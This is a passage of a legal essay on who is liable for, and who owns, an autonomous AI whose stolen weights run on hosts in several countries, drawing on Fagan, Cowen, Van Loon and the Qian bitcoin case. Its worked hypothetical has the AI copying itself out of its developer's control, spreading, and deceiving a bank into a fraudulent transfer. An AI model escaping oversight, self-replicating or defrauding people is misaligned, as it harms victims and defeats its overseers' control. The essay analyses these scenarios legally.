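| The AI copies itself | A human who meant it to spread, if there is one | The developer; the owner of any computer it breaks into | United States; the state where that computer is |
| The AI takes money or data | A human who used it for that purpose, if there is one | The bank | Canada |
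| Someone takes the AI's money | The taker | Whoever owns the money | The state where the taker acted or where the hacked machine is |

The copier in the worked case seems to have committed trade secret theft, but his motive could matter. Suppose he took the weights because he thought the AI deserved to be free, and set it up to keep whatever it earned. Prosecutors must prove that he meant to benefit "anyone other than the owner" economically, and an AI that is not a person is presumably not "anyone". They could argue that he meant to benefit the hosts, who collect rent, but he may not have cared whether the hosts profited. If he broke into a computer to get the weights, prosecutors could avoid this problem by charging him with hacking.

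If the copier intended the AI to spread from Ireland to Singapore and Brazil, he can be responsible for the later copies too, and *Motorola* suggests that American law would apply to them because the scheme began in California. If the AI had instead copied itself out of the developer's data centre unprompted, the developer would have lost control of its secret without anyone having stolen it. A person who later found a copy and kept it could still be guilty, since the statute also covers receiving a secret that one knows somebody obtained "without authorization". A host that keeps renting out its machine after the developer writes to it runs some risk of this charge. But copying in California would probably not bring an Irish host under American law if the host took no part in it.

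Suppose the bank lost its money through a fraudulent transfer. Canada has the right to prosecute, but it needs a defendant who intended the fraud or at least knew that the AI would commit it. If the copier expected the AI to earn money legally, there may be no crime, though the bank can bring a civil claim for its loss. That would also weaken Ireland's case for confiscation, which requires proof of a crime even though it doesn't require a conviction. Ireland's best argument may be that the AI earned all its money by running stolen weights, provided that the copying was an offence Irish law recognises. Where a company directs the AI, as OpenAI did in the Medicare incident, the authorities at least have someone to investigate.

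Suppose a hacker in Manchester empties the AI's wallet. Unlike copied weights, the cryptocurrency he takes is no longer where it was. The Dutch Supreme Court relied on this kind of loss in 2012, when it upheld the robbery convictions of two teenagers who had beaten a 13-year-old until he gave up an amulet and a mask in the online game RuneScape. The objects existed only as data, but the boy had controlled them and then lost them.

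Only a charge of theft would require the court to decide who owned the AI's money, so a prosecutor in Manchester could avoid the question by charging the hacker with another offence. If the hacker broke into the Irish host's machine, he committed a computer offence whoever owned the coins. If he lied to the AI to get it to pay him, the Fraud Act 2006 covers false statements made to a machine, and an intention to enrich himself is enough.

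## Who owns an AI that has left its owner's control

A prosecutor can often avoid deciding who owns an AI, but a tax office or an unpaid creditor needs to know. There may be several owners, because the machine it runs on, the model file, the rights in the weights and the money the AI earns can each belong to someone different.

| What someone might own | Likely owner in the worked case | Effect of the copying on the developer's claim |
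|---|---|---|
| The machine that runs a copy | The host | None, because the developer never owned it |
| The copy of the file on that machine | Unclear, and in some countries perhaps nobody | The developer still has its original but never held this copy |
| The trade secret in the weights, and any copyright | The developer | None, as long as the weights stay secret; any copyright would survive even a leak |
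| The money in the AI's wallet | Disputed | The developer can argue that its model earned the money |

The copy of the AI's weights is the hardest part to fit into property law. A stolen watch still belongs to its owner wherever the thief takes it, but the developer never possessed the copy in Ireland, because it was created on the host's disk. The developer can ask an Irish court to order the host to delete the copy, because the weights are still a trade secret. Trade secret law lets the developer stop others from using the information, but gives it no claim to the disk.

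A developer that loses control of a copy keeps its other rights. An owner can abandon property, but generally only on purpose. Fagan notes that courts look for evidence that the owner intended to abandon the property, and that its condition, efforts to find the owner and reports of the loss can all matter. A company that reports the theft of its weights to the FBI has plainly not abandoned them. A hobbyist who gives an agent its own wallet, destroys his password and announces that nobody owns the agent probably has abandoned it. He might still be liable for the harm it does, just as someone who dumps solvent in a ditch cannot avoid paying for the clean-up by disowning the solvent.

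### Fagan's rule for an AI with a known maker

Fagan wants every working AI to have an owner, so that someone pays its taxes, is responsible for the harm it causes and has a reason to look after it. He thinks two old rules of property law can achieve this. He would use the first, accession, when people can trace the AI to its maker. Accession gives a new thing to the owner of the thing it is most closely connected with, as a calf goes to the owner of the cow.

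His main example is a company called Parent, Inc., which builds a program called Orphan AI to search patents for gaps where a new invention could link two existing ones. Parent also instructs it to make a profit. Orphan AI finds several such inventions but does not report them. It creates a new tool, sets up a company called Orphan, Inc. and sells medical diagnostic software based on the inventions. (This assumes that the law allows memberless companies.)

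Fagan would give Parent ownership of Orphan, Inc. and everything it produces. He concedes that the standard examples of accession fit badly. A calf needs its mother and a crop needs its soil, but an autonomous AI can run far from its maker and need not resemble anything its maker owns. The closest match is the rule for goods made from two people's contributions, which go to whoever supplied the more valuable part. Orphan AI did the searching and selling, but it could have done neither without Parent building it.

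The philosopher David Hume suggested several reasons why one part of a combined object might count for more than another, including that its existence is "more separate and independent". That reason would favour Orphan. Fagan instead gives Parent the whole output on economic grounds, because Parent would invest less in building the AI if it could not keep what the AI earned. He adds that a court could also hold Parent strictly liable (without proof of fault) for what Orphan AI does.

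By this reasoning, the Californian developer would own the AI in the worked case. The developer would also have a claim to the AI's earnings, since accession gives the interest on a sum of money to the owner of the sum. Whoever copied the weights set the AI up and may have paid its first bills, but the developer's training added far more value. American courts also tend to deny accession to people who knew they were using someone else's materials.

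### Fagan's rule for an AI that nobody can trace

Accession does not work if nobody knows who made the AI. An owner might lose an AI that carries nothing to identify him, or an AI might create another without leaving a record that it did so. Someone might also make an AI untraceable on purpose, to avoid taxes or lawsuits. For such cases Fagan proposes first possession, which gives an ownerless thing to the first person who takes control of it. If the software is encrypted, that would be the first person to gain decrypted access, which is easy to verify. Fagan suggests that hot pursuit might also be enough, citing the fox-hunting case *Pierson v. Post* (1805), but the majority in that case gave the fox to the man who killed it rather than the man who had been chasing it.

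Fagan's answer also depends on where the AI is running. The law often gives bees and beavers, which settle in one place, to the owner of the land. Similarly, if a start-up finds an untraceable AI on a server that only its staff can use, Fagan would let the start-up keep it, since a former employee's program probably created it. If the AI has moved to Amazon's cloud, he would let anyone compete to capture it rather than give it to Amazon, which only rents out space and has no more reason than anyone else to improve the software.

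If the AI is harmful and on a private server, the server's owner can take control of it and shut it down. If it hides in the cloud, Fagan suggests that governments or charities offer a bounty to whoever first captures or eliminates it. He sees no advantage in making the state the owner by default, because the state would control nothing until someone caught the AI. Ireland's confiscation of Clifton Collins's bitcoin supports this, since the state owned the coins for years but could not move them. Ireland's ownership was still useful, though, because nobody who found the keys could lawfully have kept the money.

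Fagan compares an untraceable AI to an escaped wild animal. In *Mullett v. Bradley* (1898), a sea lion got away from its owner near New York, and someone caught it about two weeks later off New Jersey. The original owner could not get it back because it had returned to the wild. With most lost property, such as a ring, the finder may keep it against everyone except the true owner. A lost dog also still belongs to its owner, and Fagan himself likens one kind of untraceable AI to a pet without a tag. The dog seems the better comparison, because an AI is a manufactured product with no wild to return to. If so, a captor would have to return the AI to a developer who proved the connection.

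### Cowen and the tax problem

In a Bloomberg column, also published by Advisor Perspectives as *The Taxman Will Eventually Come for AI Too* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argued that many AIs will have no owner. He said that agents can create further agents, so it will often be impossible to assign an AI's income to a person or a company. He gives no legal reason why these AIs would be ownerless. Fagan takes Cowen to mean that nobody owns spawned agents because nobody told the original agents to create them. If so, the argument is weak, because a farmer who owns a cow also owns its calf, even if he never meant the cow to breed.

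Cowen's tax problem is more serious. Suppose two AI bookkeeping services each make a profit of $100,000 a year, and the tax on profits is 25 per cent. The one with an owner keeps $75,000, while the ownerless one keeps the full $100,000 and can afford to charge less. Owners would have a reason to give up their AIs on paper. Cowen imagines someone who programs an AI to do what he wants, renounces ownership and continues to enjoy its services tax-free. He notes that this gets easier as AIs become more reliable, because an owner can trust the AI to keep serving him after he gives it up.

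In *Helvering v. Clifford* (1940), a man put securities in trust for his wife for five years but kept control of them. The US Supreme Court held that the government could tax him on the income as if he still owned them. A court could likewise treat an AI's former owner as its owner if he still directed it. This approach would not work for an AI whose maker is dead or unknown, which is why Fagan wants to find it a new owner.

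A state could also tax the AI's transactions without finding an owner. The European Union already makes online marketplaces collect value added tax on many sales by foreign traders. Broughel, in *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents*, suggests that computing providers and payment firms collect a small charge on each transaction an agent makes. Broughel wants the charge to discourage large-scale abuse, but it would also raise money from an ownerless AI. The need to collect tax is therefore a weaker reason for giving every AI an owner than Fagan suggests, although an AI could avoid the charge by using only cryptocurrency and hosts that refuse to collect it.

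Cowen now gives more attention to cases where there is nobody to sue. *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, which he and Pearson wrote in August 2026, describes "untethered" agents, whose actions nobody can usefully trace to a human or institution that the law could hold responsible. An agent can be untethered even if its original developer is known. It may be the last in a chain of agents so long that its actions have no meaningful connection with the first agent's creator, or someone may have merged its model with another developer's. Fagan's accession rule would require a court to decide which developer had contributed more to the merged model, and experts might well disagree.

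Cowen and Pearson explore whether untethered agents would behave better if the law let them own money that they could lose, though they do not recommend the idea. Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation" that AIs would run but identifiable humans would own, and that could act only by using its own digital certificate. Cowen and Pearson object that an untethered agent has no human to name as its owner.

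### Problems with capturing an AI

It is not clear what someone who captures an AI would own. Only one hunter can catch a given elk, but if one person gets decrypted access to the Irish copy in the worked case, someone else can do the same in Singapore the next day, and the copy in Brazil keeps running. Fagan does not say who would own the other copies. If the first captor owned them all, he would have rights over software on machines he had never touched. It seems better to give him only the copy he caught, but that copy would be worth less because others could compete with it. He would not get the money either, since the key is sealed inside a chip.

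A reward could also encourage break-ins. Fagan acknowledges that current law forbids hacking into a cloud account to capture an AI, but replies that lawmakers could change it. However, a server rented by an ownerless AI may look like any other customer's, so bounty hunters would break into the accounts of ordinary businesses while searching for one. Property law normally discourages trespassing to search for valuables. In *Favorite v. Miller* (1978), which Fagan cites, a man trespassed on someone's land and dug up a piece of a statue of George III, and the Connecticut court awarded it to the landowner. A safer scheme would pay hosts to report suspicious customers and let a court decide who may access their accounts.

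Bounties can also produce more of what they are supposed to eliminate. In 1902 the French colonial authorities in Hanoi paid a bounty for each rat tail, and soon found live rats without tails, which people had released to breed. Copying an AI would be much easier than breeding rats. If a government paid for each captured copy, a bounty hunter could start a hundred copies on rented machines and turn them all in. To prevent this, the government would have to pay only once for each group of related copies, but then it would need to know which copies were related and whether any were left.

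Liability could deter people from claiming an AI. Suppose the AI can earn $50,000 a year but has caused a bank to lose $2 million. No sensible person would capture the AI if they then had to answer for the bank's claim. People may come forward if they are free of that liability, but then the bank gains nothing. Fagan proposes subsidising capture when it costs more than the AI is worth, but does not say whether a captor should pay for harm the AI has already done. A court could sell the AI free of old claims, as with an arrested ship, but it would hesitate to sell stolen weights because the buyer would get the developer's trade secret.

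A rule of first possession, which would give a lost AI to its captor, might also affect how much companies invest. In Fagan's example, an AI would be worth 100 to its developer. If the developer expects a 10 per cent chance of losing it, its expected value falls to 90, and the developer will not build it if doing so costs 91. Fagan argues that a truly accidental loss does not discourage anyone, because the developer assumed that the chance was close to zero. AI companies can hardly assume that after the incidents of 2026. The rule would therefore make building AIs somewhat less attractive, though it would also encourage developers to guard them better.

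### *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*

First possession also works only if someone can take control of the software. The Fifth Circuit's *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) concerned the core programs of Tornado Cash, which nobody could control. The Treasury had sanctioned the service because North Korean hackers laundered stolen money through it, and six users sued.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The court reasoned that property, in ordinary English, is something people can own, and that ownership requires at least some control. One of the most important parts of that control is the right to exclude others. After the founders gave up their power over the programs, in a procedure with more than 1,100 participants, nobody could exclude anyone from using them. The North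 Koreans could still withdraw their money despite the sanctions.

The Treasury also argued that the programs were contracts because, like a vending machine, they made a standing offer to anyone who sent them money. The court rejected the comparison because a vending machine, unlike the programs, has an owner who can unplug it. It also rejected the argument that the programs were services, and compared them to tools people use to provide a service. The programs were therefore not property under the Act, so the Treasury had no power to block them.

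The ruling is narrow because it interprets one American statute and covers only programs that nobody can change. The court did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that the Treasury could sanction, or whether it had an "interest" in the programs. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* points out that many similar organisations keep some control over their software, so the reasoning would not protect them. According to Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change*, the Treasury emphasised the same distinction between changeable and unchangeable programs in its March 2025 court filing about lifting the sanctions. Steptoe's *In Significant Win for Digital Asset Industry, the Fifth Circuit Invalidates Sanctions* notes that the line between the two is still unclear.

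A Florida judge had reached the opposite result in 2023, treating the programs as property the Treasury could block. That ruling no longer stands. CryptoSlate's *US Court vacates Tornado Cash sanctions ruling, orders Florida case dismissal* reports that both sides asked the appeals court to set it aside after the Treasury lifted the sanctions.

*Van Loon* probably does not cover the AI in the worked case. Each host can switch off its machine, delete the copy and keep everyone else out, so each copy is more like the vending machine than the Tornado Cash programs. The argument is harder if there are thousands of copies, because a lawyer could argue that the AI is as impossible to remove as the Tornado Cash programs, which keep running on the other Ethereum computers when one operator deletes them. The best reply is that the computers on a blockchain jointly maintain a single program, whereas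 each copy of an AI runs by itself and someone can control it separately.

Another obstacle is that the statute lets the president block property only if a foreign country or national has an interest in it. If the AI had no owner, the Treasury might be unable to show such an interest, even if the court agreed that the software was property. The Treasury could try to rely on the interest of a foreign host or of whoever copied the weights. But the host's interest may extend only to its machine and its rent, and nobody knows whether the person who copied the weights is foreign.

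### Britain's new kind of property

English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property: physical objects, such as gold bars, and rights that people enforce in court, such as debts. Cryptocurrency is neither. The UK Parliament's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, which came into force on 2 December 2025, allows something to be property in England, Wales and Northern Ireland even if it fits neither category. The Act does not list what qualifies. Courts will decide case by case, according to *Property (Digital Assets Etc.) Bill*, the UK government's factsheet on the draft law.

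The case for treating cryptocurrency as property is much stronger than the case for a file of weights. According to the factsheet, nobody can duplicate a crypto token, unlike other data. The Law Commission, which proposed the Act, asks whether a thing is "rivalrous", meaning that one person's use prevents others from making equivalent use of it at the same time. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Commission thought that digital files generally fail this test. Weights seem to fail it clearly, because the developer and all three hosts can run the same model at once without interfering with one another. But the Commission did not want hard boundaries, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out, so a court could still treat some unusual file as property.

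The Court of Appeal's *R v Lakeman* (2026) suggests how English judges may approach this. Like the Dutch Supreme Court, it held that people can steal things in the online game RuneScape, in this case gold pieces. Lewis Silkin's *Pixel plunder* (2026) explains that the gold is rivalrous because once a player has spent it, nobody else can use it. The court also distinguished the gold from the code behind it and from "pure information", according to Burges Salmon, another law firm. Someone could argue that a working AI, with its memory and customers, is likewise more than its code. But a copy could have the same memory and serve the same customers, which leaves control of the wallet as the only part of the AI that nobody can duplicate.

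Although the Act opened the way for new digital property, an English court might still refuse, as the court in *Van Loon* did, to treat the Tornado Cash programs as property. Its reason would be that any number of people can use the programs without getting in one another's way. English law could still treat the money inside them as property.

Legal recognition of something as property does not always give its owner an effective remedy. *Three Months On* (Vora, 2026) reviews the first cases under the Act. In *Yuen v Li*, decided in March 2026, a man accused his former wife of taking more than 2,300 bitcoin. The court accepted that bitcoin is property but struck out his claims for conversion and trespass to goods because they cover only physical objects. These are the usual civil claims against someone who takes another person's things, so he would have to rely on others, such as unjust enrichment.

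If English law applied to the worked case, the developer would probably not own the three copies, though it could sue people who misused its secret. The coins in the wallet would be property. The developer could claim them as profits from its stolen model, while the bank could claim any it could trace to the money it lost. Tracing them may be difficult. In *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown* (2024), the court agreed that the cryptocurrency Tether was property, but the claim failed, mainly because of problems tracing the coins.

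## Which country's law decides between rival claimants

English law has no obvious connection with the worked case, which is spread over five other countries, so a court must first decide which country's property law to apply. It does this using a connecting factor, which is a fact, such as a thing's location or a person's residence, that links the dispute to one country's law. Each court follows its own country's rules about which factor counts, so an Irish judge and a Canadian judge may choose different laws for the same coins.

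Settling the worked case requires a few more facts. The bank, which is in Toronto, lost $1 million when the AI deceived it into making a transfer. The AI turned the money into bitcoin now worth $3 million and has earned another $1 million in bitcoin from customers. The key to all the bitcoin is inside a sealed chip in the Irish host's machine. An engineer in Singapore has gained decrypted access to the copy there and shut everyone else out. She, the developer, the Irish host and the bank all claim the AI or its money, and they take the dispute to a court in Dublin.

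### The law of the place where the thing is

Nearly every country settles rival claims to a physical thing by the *lex situs*, the law of the place where the thing was when someone claims to have acquired it. In *Winkworth v Christie's* (1980), thieves stole works of art from a collector in England. A buyer acquired them in Italy and later sent them to London for auction. An English judge held that Italian law determined whether the buyer had become the owner, because the works were in Italy when the buyer acquired them.

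Applying the law of the place where property is located works well for a painting, because a buyer can find out where it is more easily than where all its earlier owners lived, and the state where it is can enforce a decision about who owns it. The rule works less well for property that is moving. Brazil's choice-of-law statute applies it to goods in general, but uses the law of the owner's domicile for goods that the owner carries or that are meant for transport elsewhere.

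The rule does not work for bitcoin. A bitcoin is only an entry on a blockchain, so when someone in Toronto pays someone in Lagos, the entry changes on thousands of computers around the world. If each computer's location counted, dozens of countries' property laws would apply to the same coin, and those laws would conflict on who owned it.

Each copy of an AI, by contrast, is a separate file in one country. A judge can apply Irish law to the Irish copy and Brazilian law to the Brazilian one, even if the answers differ, just as two people can own two copies of the same book. The *lex situs*, the law of the place where the property is located, therefore still works for each copy. It fails only for the money and for claims to "the AI" as a single thing.

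### Substitutes for location

English judges first looked to the owner's domicile to decide where a cryptoasset is located. In *Ion Science v Persons Unknown* (2020), a company and its director had sent about £577,000 in bitcoin to people posing as an investment firm. The judge thought it at least arguable that domicile was the right test, which helped the victims to sue in England, but heard argument only from the victims' side.

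In *Tulip Trading* (2022), another judge preferred the owner's residence. The difference mattered because Tulip was a Seychelles company that its founder, Craig Wright, ran from England. Tulip had lost access to its bitcoin and, according to the National Law Review, wanted the developers of the Bitcoin software to write a patch restoring its control. The Court of Appeal let the claim proceed in 2023, but Tulip dropped it in 2024. In *Smithers v Persons Unknown* (2026), the court again used the owner's residence to establish jurisdiction. It did not decide whether an owner's domicile also determines which law applies, according to an article on Mondaq, a site for law firms' briefings.

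In these disputes the victim faced either a thief who had vanished or developers who claimed nothing, so the judge could assume for the time being that the claimant was the owner. With two serious claimants the test is circular, because the applicable law depends on who the owner is, and the court can't decide that without knowing which law applies.

In a 2024 dispute over the collapsed crypto fund Three Arrows Capital, Singapore's High Court located cryptoassets where the person who controls the key resides. This test avoids circular reasoning because a court can establish who controls a key without deciding who should. However, a thief who takes the key to a lenient country may then be able to sell the coins under that country's law, and some wallets need signatures from several people, who may live in different countries. The test also assumes that a person controls the key, but an AI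 that holds its own key has no residence. A court could use the chip's location instead, but then the AI could choose the law by choosing the chip.

The issuer's seat is a sensible factor for a token that somebody issued, such as a digital share or a digital dollar, but it can't be applied to Bitcoin, which has no issuer. Swiss law uses the issuer's seat for tokens that represent a claim against the issuer, if the token doesn't specify which law applies.

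People can also choose a law by contract, which works well between a buyer and a seller. But ownership also has to hold against strangers, such as thieves, who have made no agreement with the owner. A blockchain's rules could specify a law that everyone accepts by joining, though Bitcoin's rules don't. The American model commercial code allows for such a choice. If nobody has made one, the code applies the law of the District of Columbia as a last resort, which is arbitrary but lets everyone know the default in advance.

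Finally, a court could apply its own law. This is cheap, and the judge knows the law, but the result depends on who sues first and where. States also have an incentive to compete for business. Essex Court Chambers' *Decrypting conflict of laws* (2023) describes an "arms race" to enact national rules that attract exchanges and crypto investors.

### UNIDROIT Principle 5

UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute in Rome that drafts model rules of private law, combined several of these factors in its 2023 principles on digital assets. Under Principle 5, a court takes the first of these that exists:

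1. the law that the digital asset itself expressly names;
2. the law that the system recording the asset expressly names;
3. the law of the issuer's registered seat, if outsiders can readily find out where that is;
4. a fallback that each state fills in, using parts of its own law or the UNIDROIT principles and, for anything they leave open, its ordinary rules on choice of law.

Under the first three steps, designers can get the law they want by stating it plainly. None of these steps works for bitcoin, so the court uses the fallback, and two states that have both adopted Principle 5 can still apply different laws to the same coin. A state's ordinary rules may even return the judge to the question of where the coin is.

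The principles apply only to electronic records that someone can control exclusively, meaning they can keep others from most of the record's benefit. Cryptocurrency coins meet this requirement, but a copy of an AI's weights probably doesn't. Such a copy also seems to fail the Law Commission's "rivalrous" test.

### The Law Commission's proposal

The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on law reform, proposed in June 2025 that courts should sometimes stop looking for a single applicable law. It borrowed the word "omniterritorial" from Lehmann, who had used it to argue that every state may regulate a blockchain, and applied it to private disputes. If a system is equally connected with every country, no country's property law has a better claim to apply than any other's, so a rule that picks one is arbitrary.

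The Law Commission's *Digital assets and electronic trade documents in private international law* proposes that the court instead weigh a range of factors to reach a just outcome. One factor is what the parties could legitimately expect, which might depend on the terms of a protocol they had signed up to. The proposal covers only wholly decentralised systems. The Commission finds the existing rules less of a problem where a known company decides who may take part.

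The Commission also proposed a new kind of order for people who have lost tokens through fraud or hacking. It would let them obtain information about the perpetrators or where the tokens went, without first satisfying the usual conditions for suing someone abroad. The consultation closed on 8 September 2025. In mid-2026 the Commission was still analysing the responses, and its final report was due that year.

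Some lawyers doubt that England needs anything so new, or that it can solve the problem alone. Outer Temple Chambers' *Decrypting the Situs* (2020), written well before the proposal, argued against rewriting the rules wholesale and for a practical focus on an asset's real-world effects. Essex Court Chambers notes that the Financial Markets Law Committee, a London body that studies legal uncertainty in finance, has called for an international framework as a priority. A national rule can't stop claimants from suing in another country whose judges would decide differently.

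Property law also has to be useful before there is a dispute. A lender who takes bitcoin as security wants to know today whether its claim will beat a stranger's, and it can't know that if the answer depends on what a judge later finds just. The Commission could reply that the lender can't learn much from the present test either. But countries also disagree about what is just, and that objection is harder to answer. If a fraudster buys bitcoin with her victims' money and its value rises two-hundredfold, should the victims get the bitcoin or their money back? The High Court in London has a case of this kind.

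### The 61,000 bitcoin in London

Between 2014 and 2017 a Chinese company called Lantian Gerui took the equivalent of about £4.6 billion from over 128,000 investors in a Ponzi scheme, according to the sentencing remarks in *Rex v Zhimin Qian and Seng Ling* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2025). Much of the money went back to investors, but Qian Zhimin, who had helped set up the scheme, used some of the rest to buy bitcoin and fled to Britain. In 2018 police in London seized devices holding the keys to about 61,000 bitcoin, then worth £300 million, according to the Crown Prosecution Service. Qian was sentenced to eleven years and eight months in prison in November 2025.

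British prosecutors are now asking the High Court to let the state keep the coins. Under section 281 of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a victim can stop this by showing that the property belongs to him and that someone unlawfully took it from him, or took the property it replaced. About 16,000 Chinese investors are trying to do so. They wanted the court to apply English law, while the prosecutors argued for Chinese law.

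The reason is an English doctrine called tracing. Someone whose money a wrongdoer has spent can sometimes claim what the money bought, including any increase in its value. In *Foskett v McKeown* (2000), a man used his clients' money to pay some of the premiums on his life insurance and then killed himself. The House of Lords gave the clients a proportionate share of the £1 million payout, far more than the roughly £20,000 of their money that had gone into the premiums. Caixin's *独家｜英高院裁定钱志敏案比特币追索适用中国法 受害者或与巨额增值无缘* (2026) reports that under Chinese law, the investors might recover no more than their principal and interest.

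Caixin puts Qian's average purchase price in 2014 at about 2,815 yuan per bitcoin and the price in October 2026 at about 560,000 yuan. If she spent an investor's 100,000 yuan at the 2014 price, it bought about 35 bitcoin, now worth nearly 20 million yuan. As a creditor, the same investor would get 100,000 yuan plus interest.

On 12 October 2026 Mr Justice Turner ruled that Chinese law decides whether the investors have property rights in the coins. According to U.Today's *UK Court Drops Key Ruling in Massive 61,000-Bitcoin Case*, his main reason was that the great majority of the fraudulent statements, investment agreements, payments and first bitcoin purchases were connected with China. On this account he looked at where the events took place, not at where the keys were when police found them. That makes sense, because if the location of the keys had decided the matter, Qian could have changed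 her victims' rights by taking the keys to another country.

Turner did not decide whether the investors own anything. They must still show a property right, not just a creditor's claim (Daodu, 2026, *The UK Government Holds 61,245 Seized Bitcoin*). But the ruling improves the British government's chances of keeping the coins. Law360's *Chinese Law To Govern Fraud Victims' £5B Bitcoin Claim* values them at more than £5 billion, though at the price Caixin gives they were worth about 34 billion yuan, or $5 billion. U.Today reports that investors put in about 40.2 billion yuan and received 34.1 billion back. Repaying the whole shortfall of roughly 6 billion yuan, before interest, would therefore leave more than four-fifths of the bitcoin.

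The investors may yet change the outcome. On 16 October the court gave them permission to appeal, according to Caixin's *6万枚比特币追索案再起波澜 四方博弈如何收场* (2026).

Yicai Global's *Tianjin Court to Hear USD5 Billion Crypto Asset Confiscation Case* (2026) reports that Chinese prosecutors are also seeking to confiscate the coins and that a court in Tianjin has accepted their case. Possible claimants have six months from 13 October to apply to take part, according to EconoTimes' *Tianjin Court Accepts Petition Seeking Confiscation of 61,896 Bitcoin (BTC) in Britain* (2026). An investor who loses in London might therefore recover something in Tianjin, but only if China obtains the coins.

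For a dispute over an AI's money, Turner's reported approach is more promising than trying to locate the coins, because frauds usually have victims and payments in identifiable places. But the case was an easy one for that approach, since nearly everything important had happened in one country.

### Who gets the copies

In the worked case, the Dublin court can apply the *lex situs* (the law of the place where property is located) to each copy separately, so Irish law governs the Irish copy. The host owns the disk and might want to keep the file until someone pays the rent. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), the English Court of Appeal refused to let a company hold a customer's database as security for unpaid fees, because nobody can possess a database in the sense that such security requires. An Irish judge need not follow that decision but probably would. The host would then keep its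 machine, and the developer could have the file deleted.

Singapore law governs the engineer's copy. Her best argument is first possession, but that applies only to ownerless things, and the developer never abandoned the model. Her claim fails more directly under accession, because the developer made the model. Even if a judge accepted her argument, she would own a file she could not lawfully run, because the weights would still be someone else's trade secret. She may also have committed an offence if she broke into the host's system to reach the copy. None of the four has seized the copy in Brazil, where Brazilian law applies and the developer has the only serious claim.

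The developer probably gets its way under each of the substitutes for location, because it doesn't need to own the copies to have them deleted. If the court used the owner's residence, it would have to presume an owner, and the developer is the obvious candidate, so Californian law would apply. If it used the controller's residence, the law of Singapore would again apply to the engineer's copy, and the other copies would fall under the law of wherever their hosts are based. Rules based on an issuer or a chosen law would not apply, because the copies have no issuer in the relevant sense and the four claimants have chosen no law. UNIDROIT's principles and the Law Commission's proposal would leave the copies to the ordinary rules. If the court applied its own law, Irish law would cover all three copies.

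### Who has the intellectual property

For intellectual property, a court applies the law of the country for which the owner claims protection, so the developer needs Irish copyright to stop copying in Ireland and Brazilian copyright to stop it in Brazil. Ireland follows this rule under the European Union's Rome II regulation. The developer's copyright claim would be strongest in Ireland, which protects computer-generated works. It would be weaker in Singapore, where the courts require a human author, and in Brazil, where the statute defines an author as a natural person.

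Trade secrets fall under a different part of Rome II. The Dublin court would probably apply the law of the place where the direct damage occurred. That points to California for the original copying, though the developer could argue for Irish law over the later use of the weights in Ireland. The developer should win under either law. The main danger is that the engineer publishes the weights, because the developer may then permanently lose the secret. It therefore needs an urgent order against her more than a final judgment.

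One court can decide much of this dispute. In *Lucasfilm v Ainsworth* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held that English judges could decide a claim under American copyright law against a man in London who had sold replica *Star Wars* helmets to Americans. A judge in Dublin might similarly hear a claim under Singaporean copyright law against the engineer, now that she has come to court there.

### Who gets the money

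The choice of rule matters most for the $4 million in bitcoin. The table assumes that the bank can trace its $1 million into the coins now worth $3 million.

| Rule | Law that governs the money | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| *Lex situs* | None, or that of every country with a copy of the bitcoin record | No result |
| Owner's residence | Circular; if the court presumes that each claimant owns what it claims, Ontario for the bank's coins and California for the earnings | Bank $3 million, developer $1 million |
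| Residence of whoever controls the key | None, because no person does; Ireland if the court looks at the chip | Bank $3 million; developer or Irish state $1 million |
| Issuer's seat | None for bitcoin | No result |
| Parties' choice | None, unless all four agree on a law now | Depends on the law they agree on |
| The court's own law | Ireland | Bank $3 million; developer or Irish state $1 million |
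| UNIDROIT Principle 5 | Probably Ireland, if it had adopted the principle and chose its own law as the fallback | Bank $3 million; developer or Irish state $1 million |
| Law Commission's proposal | No single law | Bank at least $1 million; the judge decides who deserves the $2 million gain |
| Place of the main events, as in Turner's ruling | Ontario for the bank's claim; unclear for the earnings | Bank $3 million; the rest uncertain |

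Ontario appears here because property law in Canada is mostly provincial. A bank in Montreal would be worse off because Quebec's civil law has no real equivalent of the constructive trust, which a judge in Toronto would use to give the bank the coins.

The bank wins under most of these rules because its claim attaches to particular coins. If the applicable law treated it only as a creditor, as Chinese law may treat Qian's investors, the bank would be worse off than they are. The investors can pursue Qian and her company, but an AI that is not a legal person can't owe anything, so the bank would have to find whoever copied the weights. The bank would face the same problem if none of its money had reached the wallet, for example if it had lost the $1 million by relying on bad advice from the AI.

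The developer's claim to the $1 million in earnings is weaker. Under Fagan's accession argument, the developer owns the earnings outright. But a cautious judge would more likely treat the person who copied the weights as the one who profited, and let the developer claim his profits. If that fails, Ireland can try to confiscate the money as the proceeds of crime. A state benefits whenever private claimants can't prove ownership, as the British government may in London.

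The engineer gets none of the money, since she controls one copy of the AI but not the key to the wallet. The Irish host is another creditor with no one to collect from. It can probably keep the rent it received before it learned what it was hosting, but it has no special claim to the wallet.

So a Dublin court would most likely let the developer have the copies deleted and give $3 million to the bank and the remaining $1 million to the developer or the Irish state.

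### Would other states recognise the judgment?

Courts have long respected a foreign judgment about a thing if the thing was in that court's country at the time. In *Castrique v Imrie* (1870), a French court had ordered the sale of an English ship at Le Havre to pay a debt. The House of Lords refused to undo the sale, even though the French judges had misunderstood English law. Other countries should likewise accept the Dublin court's ruling on the Irish copy, whatever they think of its reasoning. They have much less reason to accept a ruling from that court that binds everyone on who owns a file on a disk in Brazil.

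This test again raises the problem of where the bitcoin is located, because a foreign judge must ask whether the coins were in Ireland. The best available argument that they were is that the sealed chip was there.

A judgment can also bind particular people, which is simpler here because all four claimants went to court in Dublin. Someone who takes part in a case normally can't complain later that the court had no authority over him, so the engineer probably couldn't reargue her claim at home. But Singapore's courts more readily enforce foreign orders to pay money than orders to do something, so the developer might need a new order there to have the copy deleted. In Brazil, the Superior Court of Justice must approve a foreign judgment before it takes effect. It checks matters such as proper notice and public policy but does not rehear the dispute.

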